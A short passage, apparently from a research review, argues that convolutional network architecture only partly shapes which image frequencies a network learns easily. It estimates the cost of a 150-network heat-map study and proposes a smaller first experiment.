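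These studies support a narrower claim than Tsuzuku and Sato's. Architecture influences which frequencies a network learns from easily, but small kernels, weight sharing, depth and pooling all contribute, and the data and training can override them. None of the studies varies all four factors in combination and measures the result with heat maps. The full design above would need 150 trained networks. Mapping them with 1,000 images each would take 77 million classifications, or about 21 hours at 1,000 images per second, and training them would take much longer. A useful first step would be to repeat the perceptron comparison with published clean accuracies, a random-noise control and a convolutional network without pooling.
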